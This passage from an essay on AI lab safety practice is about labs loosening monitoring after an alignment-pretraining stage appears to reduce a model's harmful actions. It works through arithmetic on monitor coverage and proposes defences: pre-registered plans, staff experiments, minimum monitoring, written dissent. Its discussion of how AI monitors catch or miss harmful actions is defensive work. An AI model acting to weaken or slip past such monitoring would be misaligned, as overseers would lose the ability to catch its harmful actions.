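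Ordinary tests might not reveal the mistake. A test of 10,000 actions would include no harmful ones about 67 percent of the time if they occur 40 times per million, and about 37 percent of the time if they occur 100 times per million. The lab needs records of several hundred thousand actions to tell these rates apart, and those records come from the monitoring it is considering cutting.

### Recording the plan before the results

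A lab could look for offsetting by writing down its plan before it knows how well the early stage worked. The plan would give the RL budget, monitoring coverage and release date. A board member or an outside auditor would keep a dated copy. After the release, the lab would list every change to the plan, who approved it, when and why.

The best time to write the plan is before the lab decides to use alignment pretraining. A team that already expects the stage to work might plan for light monitoring from the start, and the record would then show no change. The lab could also state in advance how it will respond to good results, for example by committing to 92.5 percent coverage if harmful actions fall by more than half after RL. An auditor could then distinguish a relaxation the lab had thought through from one it made under pressure.

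The plan has to be specific, or the lab could keep to its RL budget but switch to riskier tasks, much as the rescued banks switched to riskier loans. The record should therefore list the kinds of practice task and the access each gives the model, the monitor's type and coverage, and the tests the lab will finish before release.

Suppose the lab planned four weeks of RL, 95 percent coverage and release on 1 March, but ran RL for five weeks, covered 85 percent and released on schedule. With 40 harmful actions per million, 6 would go undetected, more than the original 5. If the lab cited the model's good behaviour in the memo approving the lower coverage, that would be direct evidence of risk compensation or substitution between safeguards. If it wrote instead that setting up full coverage would have delayed the release, time recovery would be more likely.

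This test uses real decisions with money at stake, which no experiment has yet done for AI developers. But a test on one model has no comparison case. If the lab cut its monitoring after a rival released a product in February, it might have done so even without the early stage. Managers may also record a respectable reason instead of the true one, or write a plan that is easy to keep. And people who know that an auditor will read their reasons may be more careful than usual, which would be good for safety but would hide how much offsetting occurs at labs without such a record.

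By repeating the exercise over ten models, the lab could check whether coverage fell mainly after encouraging results from the early stage. If coverage fell just as often after disappointing results, the results probably were not the cause. But even a large lab might need years to collect ten comparable cases, and its rivals, staff and monitoring tools would change in the meantime.

### Showing staff two versions of one file

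A lab could run an experiment to isolate the effect of knowing about the precaution. It would prepare a file describing one model's abilities, test results, expected users and competitors. Half the participants, chosen at random, would get a version with an added paragraph saying the model had gone through alignment pretraining. Each participant would then independently set an RL budget, monitoring coverage and a release date. Because the files would otherwise be identical, any difference between the groups too large to be due to chance would come from the added paragraph.

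Both groups would see the same test results, which already reflect any improvement in behaviour. The paragraph would still be informative, since good behaviour learned from explanations might carry over better to new situations. It could also be a reason for caution if the training documents resembled the tests. A slight change in coverage in either direction might therefore be sensible, but a cut from 95 to 80 percent would be hard to defend.

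Other versions of the file could help separate the possible causes. In one, a hardware fault could have delayed the team by three weeks, with no mention of any precaution. If people who read that version shortened the testing period, they would be trying to make up lost time. To look for moral licensing, the lab could first ask some participants to approve alignment pretraining themselves, since reading about someone else's good decision does little to make people feel they have earned some leeway.

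The experiment could detect a large effect with few people. If answers on coverage had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about 28 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 7.5 points, enough to erase the gain in the example. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points would take about 250 people in each group. A large lab could recruit that many engineers, but only a few of them would ever make release decisions.

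Participants could also be more careful in the experiment than at work, because choosing 95 percent coverage would not lose them any customers. Some would guess what the researchers were looking for. Real decisions pass through several teams, which might correct one person's overconfidence or reinforce it. An afternoon's exercise could not reproduce the months of uneventful operation during which standards slipped at NASA. If the experiment found no effect, the lab would still not know how its managers behave under a deadline.

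The experiment would be most useful alongside the recorded plans. If managers said they had cut monitoring because of a rival's release, but staff in the experiment made a similar cut after only reading about alignment pretraining, the managers' explanation would deserve more scrutiny. No lab appears to have published either test. Both would take little effort, since one requires careful records and the other an afternoon of people's time.

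### Minimum monitoring and written dissent

Without waiting for the results of such tests, a lab could protect itself by setting a minimum level of monitoring before training starts and keeping to it however well the model behaves. The right minimum depends on how much the lab trusts the early stage. With a minimum of 90 percent, 4 harmful actions per million would go undetected if the stage worked as measured, and 10 if it had no effect. The minimum would have to be 95 percent to guarantee that no more than the original 5 went undetected.

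The minimum should specify both how much activity the monitor covers and how much harmful behaviour it must catch in tests with planted examples. Otherwise, the lab could keep covering 95 percent of activity but switch to a cheaper monitor that misses more.

Written dissent would help with decisions that a minimum does not cover, such as a longer RL run. Anyone who thought a change unsafe could object in writing, and the person responsible would have to answer before the change took effect. The board would receive both documents. At Uber, a written exchange might have shown the employees' objections to teams that did not know what others had switched off. But it could not have forced the company to keep the second operator, and written dissent does little good where people fear for their jobs or have stopped noticing the risk.

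The lab could also set its other safeguards, the RL budget and the monitoring, before running alignment pretraining, because alignment pretraining still works when added near the end of pretraining. Managers would then have to reopen a settled decision to relax either safeguard, which is harder than quietly choosing a looser one in the first place.

A lab should end any relaxation of safeguards when the basis for it no longer holds. A safety case of the kind OpenAI proposed in September could include the assumption that harmful actions stay below 40 per million after RL. If the lab later measured 80 per million, it would have to restore full monitoring.

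### When the risk really has fallen

Fixed rules on monitoring coverage can waste effort. Raising coverage from 87.5 to 95 percent would stop 7.5 harmful actions per million in the original model but only 3 in the better-behaved one. If spending the same money on security testing would prevent more than 3, a rule requiring the lab to spend it on monitoring would make the product less safe. Monitors also interrupt legitimate work with false alarms, and engineers who see few real problems may stop taking alarms seriously. Labs also have less reason to take a precaution if the rules never let them benefit from it.

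This is a good objection to a minimum that can never change, but a lab can allow changes without letting people under deadline pressure decide them. It could require evidence gathered after RL and approval from someone who is not responsible for the release date. It could also decide beforehand how much of the gain to keep. In the example, lowering coverage to 92.5 percent would leave 3 harmful actions undetected, so the lab would save some money and keep two-thirds of the benefit.

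If the lab cuts monitoring by dropping a whole category of work it considers safe, such as office tasks, it will collect no further evidence about that category. Monitoring a small random sample of those tasks would take few resources and could show whether harmful actions were becoming more common again.
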